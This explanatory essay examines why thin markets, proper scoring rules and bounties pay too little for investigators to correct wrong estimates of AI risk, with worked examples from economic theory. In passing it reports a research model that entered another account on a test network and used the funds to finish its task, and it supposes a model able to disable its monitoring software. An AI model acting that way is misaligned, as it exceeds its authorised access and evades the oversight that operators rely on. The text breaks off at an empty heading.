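# Why low stakes leave errors uncorrected in market and bounty schemes for AI oversight

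## Markets, bounties and scoring rules as sources of warning about AI

Prediction markets, scoring rules and bounties pay people for what they know. In a prediction market, people bet on whether an event will happen, and the price of a bet serves as an estimate of the event's probability. A scoring rule is a formula that pays forecasters according to how close their stated probabilities came to the outcome. A bounty is a reward for demonstrating a particular fault. Economists have studied markets and scoring rules for decades, and software companies have long paid outsiders who find security holes. People who worry about advanced AI have proposed using all three for oversight. They hope that paying for information will reveal early what regulators and the public would otherwise learn late, for instance that a model is more dangerous than the accepted estimate suggests.

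The hope that markets, bounties and scoring rules will provide warnings about AI requires an informed party: a person or an AI system that has, or could obtain at a cost, information showing that a current estimate is wrong.

### Who might know

The most obvious candidates work inside the laboratories, where they see training runs, internal tests and accidents before anyone else does. Outsiders usually hear of these only when the company chooses to disclose them. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its research models had got into another account on a cryptocurrency test network and used the funds there to finish its task. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), a daily digest of AI news, relayed the story from the technology press.

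The same digest recorded that Anthropic was giving six employees of METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities, roughly the same access to hardware and internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Anthropic can still require METR to redact what it publishes, so a tester may well know more than a reader of the test report.

Forecasters have no such access, but they are practised at turning public evidence into probabilities. On AI risk, that practice has not produced agreement. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, describes a tournament in which superforecasters (people with outstanding records on earlier questions) and specialists argued for months and still disagreed substantially about the dangers, so at least one group was wrong.

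AI models may also belong on the list, since they can forecast or probe other models for faults. Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything* (2026), an essay by the head of a forecasting company, reports that AI forecasters the company entered in a play-money market in January 2024 did better than most of the human traders, despite running on models that now look primitive.

Overseers, by contrast, mostly work from documents and answers that the laboratories supply. *Total research transparency would be nice*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites a friend's comparison of outside review to checking a building's security without blueprints, by asking the occupants whether they know of any unlocked doors. The occupants may answer honestly and still be wrong. People who want to volunteer information also have few ways to do so. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a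 workshop report, lists institutions that still need work, including a trusted third party to receive reports of AI incidents, modelled on American aviation's confidential reporting system, and safe-harbour arrangements for people who disclose a risk in good faith before a fix is in place.

### Three ways to pay for it

*Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) defines a prediction market as a platform where users bet on whether specific events will occur. Users bet against one another rather than a house (Fortune, 2025), and they can sell their bets before the event. The two large real-money platforms are Polymarket and Kalshi.

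A Polymarket contract pays one dollar if an event happens and nothing if it does not. In October 2026 Polymarket had a market on whether Anthropic would pause AI training by the end of the month, and 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026) reported the odds. A 40% chance corresponds to a price of about 40 cents. Someone who thought the true chance was 60% would buy, expecting to get back 60 cents on average for each 40 spent. Someone who thought it was 10% would bet against a pause, paying about 60 cents for a contract that pays a dollar if there is none, and would expect 90 cents back on average. Buying raises the price and selling lowers it. Only a trader who thinks the chance is exactly 40% has no reason to do either, so a price of 40 cents can be read as a probability of 40%.

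The reading is an approximation. Some traders buy contracts as insurance, and *We need well-capitalized prediction markets for AI impacts*, an essay by economists, points out that if such traders dislike risk, the price can drift away from the expected outcome. Still, the example shows the attraction for an overseer. An Anthropic employee who knew that nobody was planning a pause would have had a reason to sell, and the falling price would have told everyone else something. (Whether the employee could have done so lawfully, or kept the job, is a separate matter; according to Asterisk, OpenAI fired an employee in 2026 for trading on prediction markets.)

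A scoring rule works without a second trader. Suppose a regulator wants to estimate the chance that outsiders will defeat a new model's safeguards within a month of its release. The regulator asks one forecaster for a probability and promises to pay $100 minus $100 times the square of the forecaster's error. The error is the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the safeguards fail and 0 if they hold. The squared error is the Brier score, the most common measure of forecasting accuracy. A forecaster who says 35% receives $87.75 if the safeguards hold and $57.75 if they fail.

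A forecaster who shades the answer, perhaps to please the laboratory, should expect to earn less. If the forecaster believes the safeguards have a 35% chance of failing, reporting 35% earns $77.25 on average. Reporting 10% earns $99 if the safeguards hold but only $19 if they fail, which averages $71 at the forecaster's own odds. Any other dishonest report also averages less than $77.25. A payment formula is called a proper scoring rule if forecasters expect to earn the most by reporting what they believe.

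Someone has to write each question precisely enough to score, and someone has to decide afterwards what happened. That decision, called the resolution, also determines who gets paid in a market. *Accuracy Agreements*, a proposal for buying forecasts under contracts that pay by score, lists the work of writing and resolving questions as one of the scheme's weaknesses, because the client or a third party has to do work that an ordinary consultant would have done.

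A bounty sponsor pays for a demonstration, not for a probability estimate. A laboratory might offer $20,000 to the first person who finds a way past its model's refusal to help with biological weapons, and pay once it has checked that the method works. Someone who searches for three weeks and finds nothing earns nothing, even though the failed search is also evidence about the safeguard. The bounty therefore rewards people for correcting an estimate that is too optimistic, but not one that is too pessimistic. An unclaimed bounty is also hard to interpret, because the fault may not exist or nobody may have thought the reward worth three weeks of work.

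### Order books and market makers

A market platform keeps an order book, which is a list of standing offers to buy or sell, each with a price and a quantity. The bid is the highest price at which anyone currently offers to buy, and the ask is the lowest price at which anyone currently offers to sell.

Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* shows how bid and ask prices become the single percentage that newspapers quote. Traders bet on what Anthropic will be worth when it first sells shares to the public. For the band from $1.50 to $1.75 trillion, a Yes contract cost 68.3 cents and a No contract 37.3 cents. One Yes and one No together always pay a dollar, so buying No at 37.3 cents amounts to selling Yes at 62.7 cents. The bid was therefore 62.7 cents and the ask 68.3 cents, and the headline figure of 65.5% is their midpoint.

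The same arithmetic gives a wider range for a less popular band. Yes on $2.00 to $2.25 trillion cost 11.1 cents and No cost 96.8 cents, which puts the bid for Yes at 3.2 cents. The page displayed 7%, but a trader who thought the true chance was 5% or 10% could not have expected to profit at the posted prices.

Liquidity is the amount a trader can buy or sell before the price moves by a given amount. A thin market has few traders and little on offer near the current price. One remedy is a market maker, a person or program that always offers to buy and sell at posted prices. A human market maker earns the gap between the bid and ask prices but risks losing money to traders who know more. An overseer wants those traders to take part, and the market maker's losses pay them.

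### The case for a market in warnings

Respected scholars have long argued that markets can pool information. Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that prices gather scattered local knowledge better than any central planner could. In 2007, according to Asterisk, Kenneth Arrow, Daniel Kahneman and other scholars declared that prediction markets could substantially improve public and private decisions.

A contributor to an online forum has proposed that prediction markets could keep the public, civil society and policymakers aware of what goes on inside AI companies, because they combine public information well and also draw private information out of insiders. The contributor adds that politicians already respond to market prices, citing the replacement of Joe Biden as a presidential candidate in 2024, and suggests that donors might subsidise the most important markets. A subsidy here is money that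 a sponsor puts into a scheme and expects to lose to informed parties in return for information.

There is evidence that the mechanism works when enough money is at stake. Scott Alexander's January 2026 column *Mantic Monday* describes a trader who bet heavily on María Corina Machado twelve hours before the 2025 Nobel Peace Prize was announced, moving her probability from 4% to 73% and giving anyone watching the price early warning. She won, and the trader made about $70,000. By one account, the trader had found a draft of the announcement in an unpublished part of the prize's website.

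The same property alarms people when the secret is dangerous. Landymore (2026), in *Insider Trading on Polymarket Is Revealing Military Secrets*, described insiders' bets as broadcasting military plans, and *Price as Focal Point* (2026) warns that a sharp price move before an official announcement can turn classified information into a public signal. The forum contributor concedes that a market on AI might likewise leak things that ought to stay private, and that people who expect leaks may change their behaviour for the worse. The contributor also concedes that it might make the laboratories' own staff even richer, since they have the best information and the best tools for trading on it.

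Two of the contributor's other worries are more fundamental, because they concern whether the market would produce a warning at all. One is how to ensure enough liquidity. The other is that a trader who correctly bets that AI will kill everyone cannot collect. Scrooge McDuck, a pseudonymous user of the forum LessWrong, observes in *Scrooge McDuck's Shortform* that markets on extinction on Manifold, a play-money site, trade more like opinion polls. A comment on Kendiukhov's *AI Doom Markets*, a post presenting several of these markets, calls them "mana-weighted polls", after the site's currency, mana.

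Asterisk's survey of the real-money platforms gives another reason to be cautious about calling markets a source of warning. It found thousands of markets, with $3.8 billion in volume, that track risks such as wars and bank failures, and judged many of them useful for following a danger already in the news. It did not find them detecting new dangers, because a story has to be large before it attracts enough traders to make the price informative. An overlooked flaw in an AI model has, almost by definition, not yet drawn that much attention.

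### Importance and stakes

The importance of a question is the harm that follows if people act on a wrong answer. The stakes are the money or other reward that an informed party can gain or lose in the scheme. Nothing in the design of a market ties the stakes to the importance of the question.

Markets on AI can attract far less money than markets on sport. Nusca (2026), in *Thanks to $5.7 billion in Kalshi and Polymarket bets*, reported wagers of $5.69 billion on the World Cup final between Spain and Argentina. That is more than two hundred times the $25 million total volume of the dozens of AI markets that Asterisk counted, which mostly concerned which company would have the top-ranked model on a given date. The figures for catastrophe are smaller still. *Will AI be directly responsible for causing an accident*, a Manifold question about an accident with at least 500 deaths before 2028,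 stood at 21% based on six traders and 103 units of play money. These sums are not strictly comparable, since play money is not dollars and trading volume counts a contract again each time it changes hands, but no plausible adjustment would close a gap of that size.

Prediction markets have also drawn little money on serious subjects other than AI. When Kalshi opened in 2021, during the pandemic, its weekly questions on Covid cases and vaccinations attracted an average of $8,000 each. Roughly 90% of its volume now comes from sport. Alexander includes "Will AI be misaligned?" in a list of questions that underlie large disagreements, and finds that the big platforms offer little on such questions.

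Everyone who reads an accurate price on an AI danger benefits from it, but the trader who made it accurate keeps only the winnings from the trade. If those winnings are small, traders have little reason to correct errors. Football betting markets attract money because supporters enjoy betting on matches, whereas an important question about AI offers larger winnings only if someone who cares about the answer adds money to the market. *We need well-capitalized prediction markets for AI impacts* therefore asks AI laboratories, technology companies and philanthropists to provide that money.

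Advocates of prediction markets usually answer doubts about accuracy by arguing that anyone who notices a wrong price can make money by trading against it, which moves the price towards the truth. This works only if the correction is worth making. *Proposal*, a plea for better-funded AI markets by an active Polymarket trader, shows how this condition can fail. The trader was interested in whether AI would win a gold medal at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, but the order book was thin and Polymarket was paying only five dollars a day to people who posted offers. The trader writes that the likely response to an odd price in an illiquid market is to skip the research and do something else. The price then stays wrong even though someone has noticed the error.

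## When correcting a wrong price pays

Traders can sensibly leave a wrong price alone in an illiquid market. The possible gain from correcting it depends on the size of the error and on how many contracts, or shares, other people are offering between the wrong price and the right one.

### The reward for moving a price

Suppose sellers have spaced their offers evenly, so that anyone who wants to push the price up has to buy D shares for every dollar of movement. (No price in a prediction market moves by a whole dollar, but the unit keeps the formula short. A density of 62,500 shares per dollar is 625 shares per cent.) An informed party believes that the true probability is above the price by an amount e. The first share they buy earns e on average, because it costs the old price and is worth the true probability. Each later share costs slightly more and earns slightly less, and the last one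 earns nothing, because by then the price is right. They have bought D × e shares at an average gain of e/2. The correction reward, meaning the expected gain from moving a wrong estimate to the right one, is therefore

D × e² / 2.

The sum is the same for a price that is too high, with selling in place of buying.

The reward for correcting a price grows with the square of the error, so small errors are worth very little. A trader who finds a smaller error makes less on each share and can trade fewer shares before the price is right. Halving the error therefore quarters the reward. *Minimum Viable Liquidity*, by a former Kalshi market maker writing as ufoholdings, puts the reward at roughly the price gap times the liquidity. The essay defines liquidity as the amount one can trade before the price reaches the true value. That amount shrinks along with the gap, so the reward shrinks faster than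 the gap does.

The trader has to set this reward against the cost of information, c, which is what it takes in time, money and risk to find out that the estimate is wrong. Correcting the price pays only if D × e²/2 is greater than c, or in other words if the error is larger than

√(2c / D).

The break-even error is the error at which the profit from correcting the price equals the informed party's costs. Smaller errors stay in the price. If 625 shares are on offer at each one-cent step in price, an informed party with costs of $50 will correct errors of more than 4 percentage points. With costs of $2,000, the party will correct only errors of more than 25 points. To halve the break-even error, a sponsor has to quadruple the number of shares on offer at each step.

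The formula applies when the error is already known. Someone deciding whether to investigate does not yet know what they will find, so they have to average the reward over the possible findings.

### An example with numbers

Suppose traders can bet on whether a defined safety incident will happen at an AI company within a year. The price is 2 cents, so the public estimate is 2%. An investigation costing $2,000 has a one in ten chance of finding a warning sign. Anyone who sees the sign should raise their estimate to 10%, and anyone who investigates and finds nothing should lower theirs to about 1.1%, because the two results, weighted by their chances, must average to the original estimate (0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 1.11% = 2%). The order book has 625 shares on offer for each cent the price moves, up or down.

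In the first case, a trader already knows about the warning sign, perhaps an employee who came across it at work. They buy shares until the price rises from 2 cents to 10 cents, which takes 8 × 625 = 5,000 shares at an average of 6 cents, for a total of $300. The shares will pay $5,000 if the incident happens. At a probability of 10%, the expected payout is $500 and the expected profit is $200. The formula gives the same profit, 62,500 × 0.08² / 2 = $200.

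An outsider has to investigate first. If they find the warning sign, they too can expect $200. If they find nothing, the price is too high by 0.89 cents, and selling 556 shares earns about $2.50 (62,500 × 0.0089² / 2). So before investigating, the outsider expects about $22 (0.1 × $200 + 0.9 × $2.50).

A trader who has the warning sign can expect to make $200 from it, but the investigation costs ninety times as much. To break even, the trader would need an order book with 56,250 shares at each one-cent price step instead of 625. The trader's profit doesn't depend on how much harm the incident would do. If the incident would cause $1 billion of damage, the warning sign adds $80 million to the expected loss, but the trader can still expect to make only $200.

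At low prices, correcting an overestimated risk is even less profitable than correcting an underestimated one. A price of 2 cents can fall by at most 2 cents, so a trader who could prove the incident impossible would earn no more than $12.50.

But the cost of information can fall below $2,000 if work can be reused. ufoholdings describes how a handful of traders built models of American inflation for Kalshi's monthly markets. Casual traders' losses paid for the first version, which took months of work. After that, each new forecast took perhaps an hour, so a few hundred dollars of expected profit was enough to keep the modellers trading, and their forecasts accurate, after the casual traders had left. An investigator of AI systems could also reuse work, for instance by running the same tests on every new model. Less work could be reused to answer a question about a single company's unreported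 accident.

### What comes off the reward

The $200 figure depends on the first share costing 2 cents. If 2 cents is only the midpoint between a lowest selling price of 3 cents and a highest buying offer of 1 cent, the investigator who found the warning sign earns 62,500 × 0.07² / 2, or $153. The investigator who found nothing cannot sell at a profit. A trading fee of one cent per share has the same effect.

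Risk makes the trade even less attractive. Even with a genuine warning sign, the buyer loses the whole $300 nine times out of ten, after having the money tied up for up to a year. Someone who follows the Kelly rule, a common way of sizing bets so that wealth grows fastest in the long run, would not buy all 5,000 shares. A buyer with $50,000 would stop when the price reached about 9.2%. One with $5,000 would stop at about 6.6%, leaving the rest of the error uncorrected even though an informed party had traded on it.

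The offers may also move. *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading* (Kyle, 1985) models an insider who places a single order alongside people trading at random. Market makers see only the total order and set one price for everybody. The insider buys half as much as someone working through a fixed order book would, because each extra share raises the price of all the others. If D is the depth of this market, the profit is D × e²/4, half the order-book figure. In the example, the profit is $100 and the price rises to 6% on average. If trading continues over many rounds, the insider's trades gradually reveal the rest of the information, and the price reflects all of it by the end.

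In Kyle's model, the depth D is greater when there is more random trading and smaller when market makers suspect that an insider knows a lot. Doubling the random trading doubles the insider's profit and leaves the price just as accurate. If the question is about one laboratory's internal accidents, the most likely trader is an employee of that laboratory, so market makers have good reason to offer few shares.

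### Why prices cannot contain everything

In a market without a subsidy, an informed trader's winnings come from other traders. Grossman and Stiglitz showed in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980) that this limits how accurate prices can become.

In the model, a trader can learn one part of an asset's value by paying c, but nobody can learn the other part in advance. Traders pay only if doing so leaves them better off. Those who do not pay can still see the price, and they know from long experience how prices relate to values. Each trader is small enough to treat the price as given.

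Suppose now that the price reveals everything the informed traders know. Anyone can then learn the information from the price for free, so the traders who paid c are worse off than those who did not, and they stop paying. But if everybody stops, the price contains no information, and somebody can profit by paying for it, provided c is not too high. Neither situation can last, so an equilibrium is possible only if something else also moves the price. In the model this is a random supply of the asset, which prevents uninformed traders from telling whether a high price reflects good news or a temporary shortage. In equilibrium, some traders pay for information and others do not, the two groups do equally well, and the price reveals some of the information but never all of it.

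The model gives an exact figure for what is missing. The share of the learnable information that does not reach the price is

(exp(2ac) − 1) / n,

where a measures how much traders dislike risk and n is the variance of the learnable part of the value divided by the variance of the unlearnable part. More expensive information makes the price worse. When the expression reaches 1, nobody buys information at all, and the market has fallen below its participation threshold, the level of reward below which no informed party takes part.

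The formula doesn't include the amount of random trading, which seems to contradict the example above, where the outcome depends on the number of shares on offer. In the model, more random trading makes information more profitable, which draws in informed traders until the price is exactly as accurate as before. Less random trading drives informed traders out, again without changing accuracy, even as their share of the market shrinks towards zero. This result depends on the model allowing traders to be arbitrarily small. A real market might have six participants, each of whom must either pay the full $2,000 to investigate or not investigate. If the other participants together stand to lose less than $2,000 to an investigator, nobody will investigate. Grossman and Stiglitz found that trade shrinks to zero as the randomness disappears.

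In experiments, people sometimes pay for information that does not repay its cost. Page and Siemroth (2017), in *An experimental analysis of information acquisition in prediction markets*, found that laboratory traders bought too much information, lost money on average after paying for it, and did not learn to stop. Their extra buying made prices more accurate. A working paper by Brice Corgnet and colleagues, excerpted in Macrosynergy's *Information inefficiency in market experiments*, similarly reports that among 240 subjects, those who bought more signals made more from trading but less overall. In that study, however, prices stayed well away from true values even in the sessions with the most information.

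Some people will therefore investigate at a loss, out of curiosity or overconfidence, and a market on AI might benefit from them. But spending $2,000 in the hope of $22 is a much bigger mistake than buying one signal too many in a laboratory session, so it would be rash to count on many people making it.

### Who would take the other side

Grossman and Stiglitz asked who would pay for information. Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, concluded that under certain conditions nobody would trade with a person who already has it.

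Before the new information arrives, people must already have made every trade worth making for other reasons, such as insurance. They must not enjoy risk. They may start with different opinions, but they must agree about what any given piece of evidence would mean. When a trade takes place, it must be common knowledge that everyone accepts it, meaning that each trader knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. Under these conditions, private information cannot lead to a trade that makes anyone better off, and traders who dislike risk do not trade at all. *Learning and Belief Based Trade* cites earlier and later work extending the result to traders who are indifferent to risk.

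The reason is that a willingness to bet gives something away. Milgrom and Stokey illustrate this with two people considering an even one-dollar bet. The first wins if the outcome is A and the second wins if it is B. There are five possible states of the world, with these probabilities:

| State | and outcome A | and outcome B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
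| 4 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

The first person cannot tell state 1 from 2, or 3 from 4. The second cannot tell 2 from 3, or 4 from 5. If the state is 3, both want to bet. The first person knows only that it is 3 or 4, which makes A twice as likely as B. The second knows only that it is 2 or 3, which makes B twice as likely as A.

If they think harder, they stop wanting to bet. The second person would refuse in state 1, where A is the likely outcome. So when the first person is unsure between 1 and 2, the second person's acceptance means the state is 2, where A usually loses, and the first person should refuse. By the same reasoning, the second person should refuse when unsure between 4 and 5. That leaves state 3 as the only one in which both would accept, and the odds there are exactly even, so anyone with even a slight dislike of risk turns the bet down.

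The person who has seen the warning sign faces the same problem. If a stranger suddenly wants 5,000 shares in an obscure question about AI safety, sellers should suspect that the stranger knows something and withdraw their offers. Wang (2020) observes in *Automated Market Makers for Decentralized Finance (DeFi)* that a lone informed participant who expects this reaction may release the information gradually or not trade at all.

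A market maker who cannot withdraw has to raise prices instead. *Price and information dynamics in financial markets* (Vives, 2009) sets out a simplified version of a model by Lawrence Glosten and Paul Milgrom that shows by how much. Suppose that some traders know the result of the investigation, while the rest buy, sell or do nothing with equal probability. If half of the traders are informed, a market maker who has to break even will sell the first share at 3.8 cents. If nine in ten are informed, the price is 7.8 cents, which removes most of the profit from correcting the 8-cent error. The market maker has to recover its losses from the uninformed traders, so the scheme cannot pay for information if there are too few of them.

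Real markets do not satisfy all of Milgrom and Stokey's conditions. Informed people do find others to trade with, and *ForesightFlow* (Nechepurenko, 2026) cites an estimate of about $143 million in suspicious profits on Polymarket over two years. *More on Arrow's Explanatory Gap and the Milgrom-Stokey Argument* (Uneasy Money blog, 2021) objects to the theorem's assumption of rational expectations, under which every trader can in effect work out the equilibrium price, leaving how prices form unexplained. The condition that traders agree on what evidence means is also doubtful for AI. The specialists and superforecasters who argued for months without converging might well read the same warning sign differently, and then they could trade with each other, each believing the trade was a good one.

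We can still use the theorem to list the people a market needs. One group is uninformed traders who bet for fun or out of conviction. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) found such people in Kalshi's 2024 election markets, where casual traders, who accounted for only 7% of the volume, tended to bet on their own party's candidates. Traders with more than 100 trades accounted for the other 93% and did not show this partisan pattern. Even would-be manipulators can help, because their losses attract informed traders, according to earlier research reviewed in *Crowds Believe in You* (2026). But a question about a laboratory's containment procedures has very few partisans compared with the millions in an American presidential election.

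Hedgers are another possibility. An insurer that would have to pay out after an AI incident might buy shares at 3 cents even if it thinks they are worth 2, just as homeowners pay more for fire insurance than they expect to get back in claims. The seller earns a premium for taking on the risk, so both sides gain even though neither has private information. But the market must be large enough to cover a worthwhile part of the insurer's losses, and 5,000 shares would cover only $5,000.

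Failing both, a sponsor can supply the losses. Wang gives the usual remedy, an automated market maker whose costs a patron bears.

### More than one informed party

When several parties are informed, rather than one, their behaviour depends on how their pieces of information fit together. *Informational Substitutes* (Chen and Waggoner, 2017) distinguishes substitutes, where having one piece of information makes the other worth less, from complements, where it makes the other worth more. For someone deciding whether to take an umbrella, a barometer reading and a look at the clouds are substitutes. The temperature and the dew point are complements, because rain is likely when the two are close together, which cannot be seen from either figure alone.

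If two employees have seen the same warning sign, the first to trade can expect $200 and the second gets nothing, so both trade immediately and the overseer learns the news right away. Chen and Waggoner proved that this happens in every equilibrium when the signals are substitutes in a suitably strong sense.

When traders' signals are complements, each trader has a reason to wait for the other to trade first. Suppose one employee knows that a model can disable its monitoring software, and another knows that a customer has given the model the necessary permissions. Either fact alone would raise the estimate from 2% to 3%, and both together would raise it to 10%. Whoever trades first earns about $3. Whoever trades second can infer the first fact from the new price, add their own, and earn $153 for moving the price from 3% to 10%. *False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets*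 (2022) works through a case in which one trader can act both before and after another, and finds that with complements this trader reveals nothing until the last turn. For an overseer, the danger is that the incident happens while traders are waiting. Chen and Waggoner looked for a general way to design payment rules that turn any set of signals into substitutes, but their answer was largely negative.

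Competition can, however, deter people who have yet to investigate. Suppose a sponsor makes the market deep enough that a lone investigator would expect to earn $3,000 from an investigation that costs $2,000. Two people are deciding whether to investigate, and neither can see what the other is doing. If both investigate, each has an even chance of trading first, so each person's expected earnings fall to $1,500, less than the cost. If both use the same strategy, the only equilibrium is for each to investigate with a probability of two-thirds. They then duplicate each other's work four times in nine, and neither investigates one time in nine.

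With ten potential investigators, the chance that nobody looks rises to about 37%, because each is so wary of arriving second that they investigate less than one time in ten. They could avoid this by announcing their plans, or the sponsor could commission one of them directly. Without such coordination, having many people able to check a question does not guarantee that anyone has. Similarly, in the experiment excerpted by Macrosynergy, subjects who learned that others were buying information bought less of it themselves.

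## Scoring rules and the cost of finding out

When a sponsor pays a forecaster directly, the money doesn't come from other traders, who might withdraw for fear of losing it. But the forecaster still has to find out whether the public estimate is wrong. Suppose the sponsor pays $100 minus $100 times the squared error on the question about the safety incident, where the public estimate is 2%. A forecaster who reports 2% without investigating has an expected payment of $98.04. One who spends $2,000 on the investigation and then honestly reports 10% or 1.1%, depending on what they find, has an expected payment of $98.11. Honest reporting is the best strategy for both, but the investigation raises the expected payment by only seven cents.

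Liu and Saona (2026) point out in *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* that a proper scoring rule may therefore pay too little for research, and that some proper rules pay far more for it than others.

### The quadratic rule

The $100 payment is an example of the quadratic scoring rule. With a maximum payment of M, a report of r and an outcome x (1 or 0), the forecaster receives

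M × (1 − (x − r)²).

A forecaster who believes the probability is q, and says so, expects a squared error of q(1 − q), and so a payment of M × (1 − q + q²). Before investigating, the forecaster's belief is the public estimate p, called the prior, and the expected payment is M × (1 − p + p²). The investigation replaces p with an updated belief q, which nobody can predict but which must equal p on average. When we subtract the second payment from the first and average over the possible findings, the single q and p cancel. The expected gain from the information is

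M × (E[q²] − p²),

where E stands for the average. This is the maximum payment times the variance of the updated belief.

In the running example, the variance is 0.1 × 0.08² + 0.9 × 0.0089², or about 0.00071. Each $1,000 of maximum payment therefore adds about $0.71 to an investigator's expected payment, so the maximum must be about $2.8 million to cover the $2,000 cost.

An evenly spaced order book like the one in the previous section, with D shares per dollar of price movement, pays an investigator exactly what a quadratic rule with a maximum of D/2 would add. The book of 62,500 shares per dollar corresponds to a maximum of $31,250, which again gives a reward of $22.

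### The V-shaped rule

Under any proper scoring rule, an honest forecaster's expected earnings, plotted against their belief, form a curve that is straight or bends upwards. Where the curve is straight, information doesn't raise expected earnings, because the earnings at 10% and at 1.1%, weighted by the probability of reaching each belief, average out to the earnings at 2%. *Optimal Scoring Rule Design* (Chen and Yu, 2021) treats the gain from information as a measure of how much the curve bends.

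A cap on payments limits how much the curve can bend. The quadratic rule spreads its bend evenly from 0% to 100%, so most of it lies at beliefs the investigation could never produce. In *Optimization of Scoring Rules*, Li, Hartline and colleagues (2022) looked for the rule that gives the largest gain when every payment must lie between zero and a fixed maximum. For a single yes-or-no question, they proved that the best rule puts all of the bend at the prior. The curve is then two straight lines that meet there in a V.

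For a prior below one half, the payments are simple. A forecaster who reports the prior or anything higher receives M if the event happens and nothing if it does not. A forecaster who reports less than the prior receives M × p/(1 − p) if the event does not happen and nothing if it does. With a prior of 2% and a maximum of $245,000, the payments are:

| Report | Incident | No incident |
|---|---|---|
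| 2% or more | $245,000 | $0 |
| Less than 2% | $0 | $5,000 |

Someone who has not investigated expects $4,900 from either kind of report (2% of $245,000, or 98% of $5,000). That is M × p, the lowest point of the V, and any news improves on it. If the updated belief q is above the prior, the forecaster gains M × (q − p). If it is below, the gain is M × (p − q) × p/(1 − p). Since q averages p, the average amount by which it exceeds p must equal the average amount by which it falls short. Writing (q − p)⁺ for the excess, counted as zero when q is below p, the total expected gain is

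M × E[(q − p)⁺] / (1 − p).

In the running example, the excess is 8 percentage points one time in ten, or 0.008 on average. Dividing by 0.98 gives about $8.16 per $1,000 of maximum payment, so a maximum payment of $245,000 exactly covers the $2,000 cost. This yield is more than eleven times that of the quadratic rule.

The gain is also proportional to how far the forecaster's belief moves, not to the square of that distance, so research that moves the belief half as far earns half as much.

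The drawback is that the V-shaped rule barely rewards precision. A forecaster earns the same for any report above 2%, so one who believes 10% loses nothing by saying 60%. Li and colleagues address this by mixing in a little of a rule that does reward precision. If the sponsor puts 1% of the maximum into the quadratic rule and the rest into the V-shaped one, the gain drops only from $8.16 to $8.09 per $1,000, and reporting exactly what they believe becomes the forecaster's only best choice.

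Questions about rare events are expensive under any scoring rule. Suppose the $2,000 investigation could show for certain whether the incident would happen. It would then yield $20 per $1,000 of maximum payment under the V-shaped rule and $19.60 under the quadratic rule, so the sponsor would need a maximum of about $100,000 under either. On a question with even odds, conclusive research yields half the maximum, so a maximum of $4,000 would be enough. The V-shaped rule does better in the running example because the evidence there is weak, with a warning sign raising the probability to only 10%.

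### Maximum and expected payments

The sponsor expects to pay $6,900 on average. It owes $245,000 only if the forecaster finds the warning sign and the incident then happens, which has a probability of 1%. A forecaster who investigates and finds the sign expects $24,500, and one who investigates and finds nothing expects about $4,944. Of the $6,900 average, $2,000 covers the investigation and $4,900 is what the forecaster could have received for doing nothing.

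A sponsor with hundreds of such questions can budget for the average payment, but a sponsor with only one must have the full amount available. According to Li and colleagues, earlier work by Luis Zermeno found that V-shaped rules also minimize the expected payment. The quadratic rule does worse here too, with an expected payment of about $2.76 million out of a maximum of $2.8 million. The forecaster could collect nearly all of that expected payment by repeating the public estimate.

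The sponsor could instead pay only for improvement on the public estimate's score. Under the quadratic rule, the average payment would fall to $2,000. But a forecaster who found the warning sign and reported 10% would owe the sponsor $27,000 if no incident followed, which would happen nine times out of ten. Few people would sign such a contract, though traders in a market scoring rule, which the next section describes, accept a version of it.

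### Questionnaires with many questions

Surveys about AI risk usually ask more than one question. For *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) sent monthly surveys on AI's progress and effects to 339 experts, who spent a median of 44 minutes on each. If a sponsor paid an expert up to $1,000 for answering 50 yes-or-no questions, based on the average of the 50 scores, each question would add at most $20 to the payment.

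In an example of this kind from Li and colleagues, an expert answers 50 questions, each worth up to $20 and each starting at even odds. One round of research covers the whole list and has a 1 in 50 chance of settling each question. On average it settles one, which raises the expert's expected reward by half of that question's $20, or $10. With n questions and a 1/n chance of settling each, the gain is 1/(2n) of the maximum total reward, so a longer questionnaire gives the expert less reason to prepare. Drawing one question at random and scoring it for the full $1,000 does not help, because the expected gain is still $10.

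Their alternative is to score only the question on which the expert expects to earn most. The expert can name that question and answer no others. Any settled question is then worth $500, and the chance of settling at least one is 64%, so the research earns about $318. That figure never falls below $316, however long the list becomes. Li and colleagues proved that the best rule of this kind always achieves at least an eighth of the largest possible gain, even when the questions are related.

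This suits an overseer looking for warnings, since experts would choose the question on which their evidence differs most from the accepted view. It is less suitable for a survey, because the experts have nothing at stake in their other 49 answers.

When each question needs its own research and is scored separately, the total the sponsor must offer grows with the number of questions. *Optimal Scoring Rules for Multi-dimensional Effort* (Hartline, Shan and colleagues, 2022) starts with a single question at even odds, on which research costs c and has a probability s of revealing the answer. To make the research worth doing, the maximum payment must be at least 2c/s. If the research costs $200 and succeeds one time in ten, the sponsor must offer up to $4,000. For a hundred such questions, the maximum payments total $400,000.

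A sponsor who could watch the forecaster work would pay the $20,000 the research costs. Hartline and colleagues proved that a sponsor who cannot watch needs at most eleven times as much, here $220,000, to obtain research of at least equal value. Their rule adds up the scores, subtracts a constant, and cuts off the result at zero and the maximum. With many independent questions, the total is rarely far from its average, so the cut-offs seldom weaken the incentive.

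As before, even a forecaster who does nothing and admits it receives half of the maximum, or $110,000. If the sponsor can pay at most $20,000, Hartline and colleagues can guarantee only 1/1,091 of the best achievable value, although that is a worst case and typical results may be much better. Their proofs also assume that the questions are independent and have even odds. Questions about AI accidents are often related and their odds are often far from even, so the factor of eleven isn't reliable for them.

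### Forecasters who dislike risk

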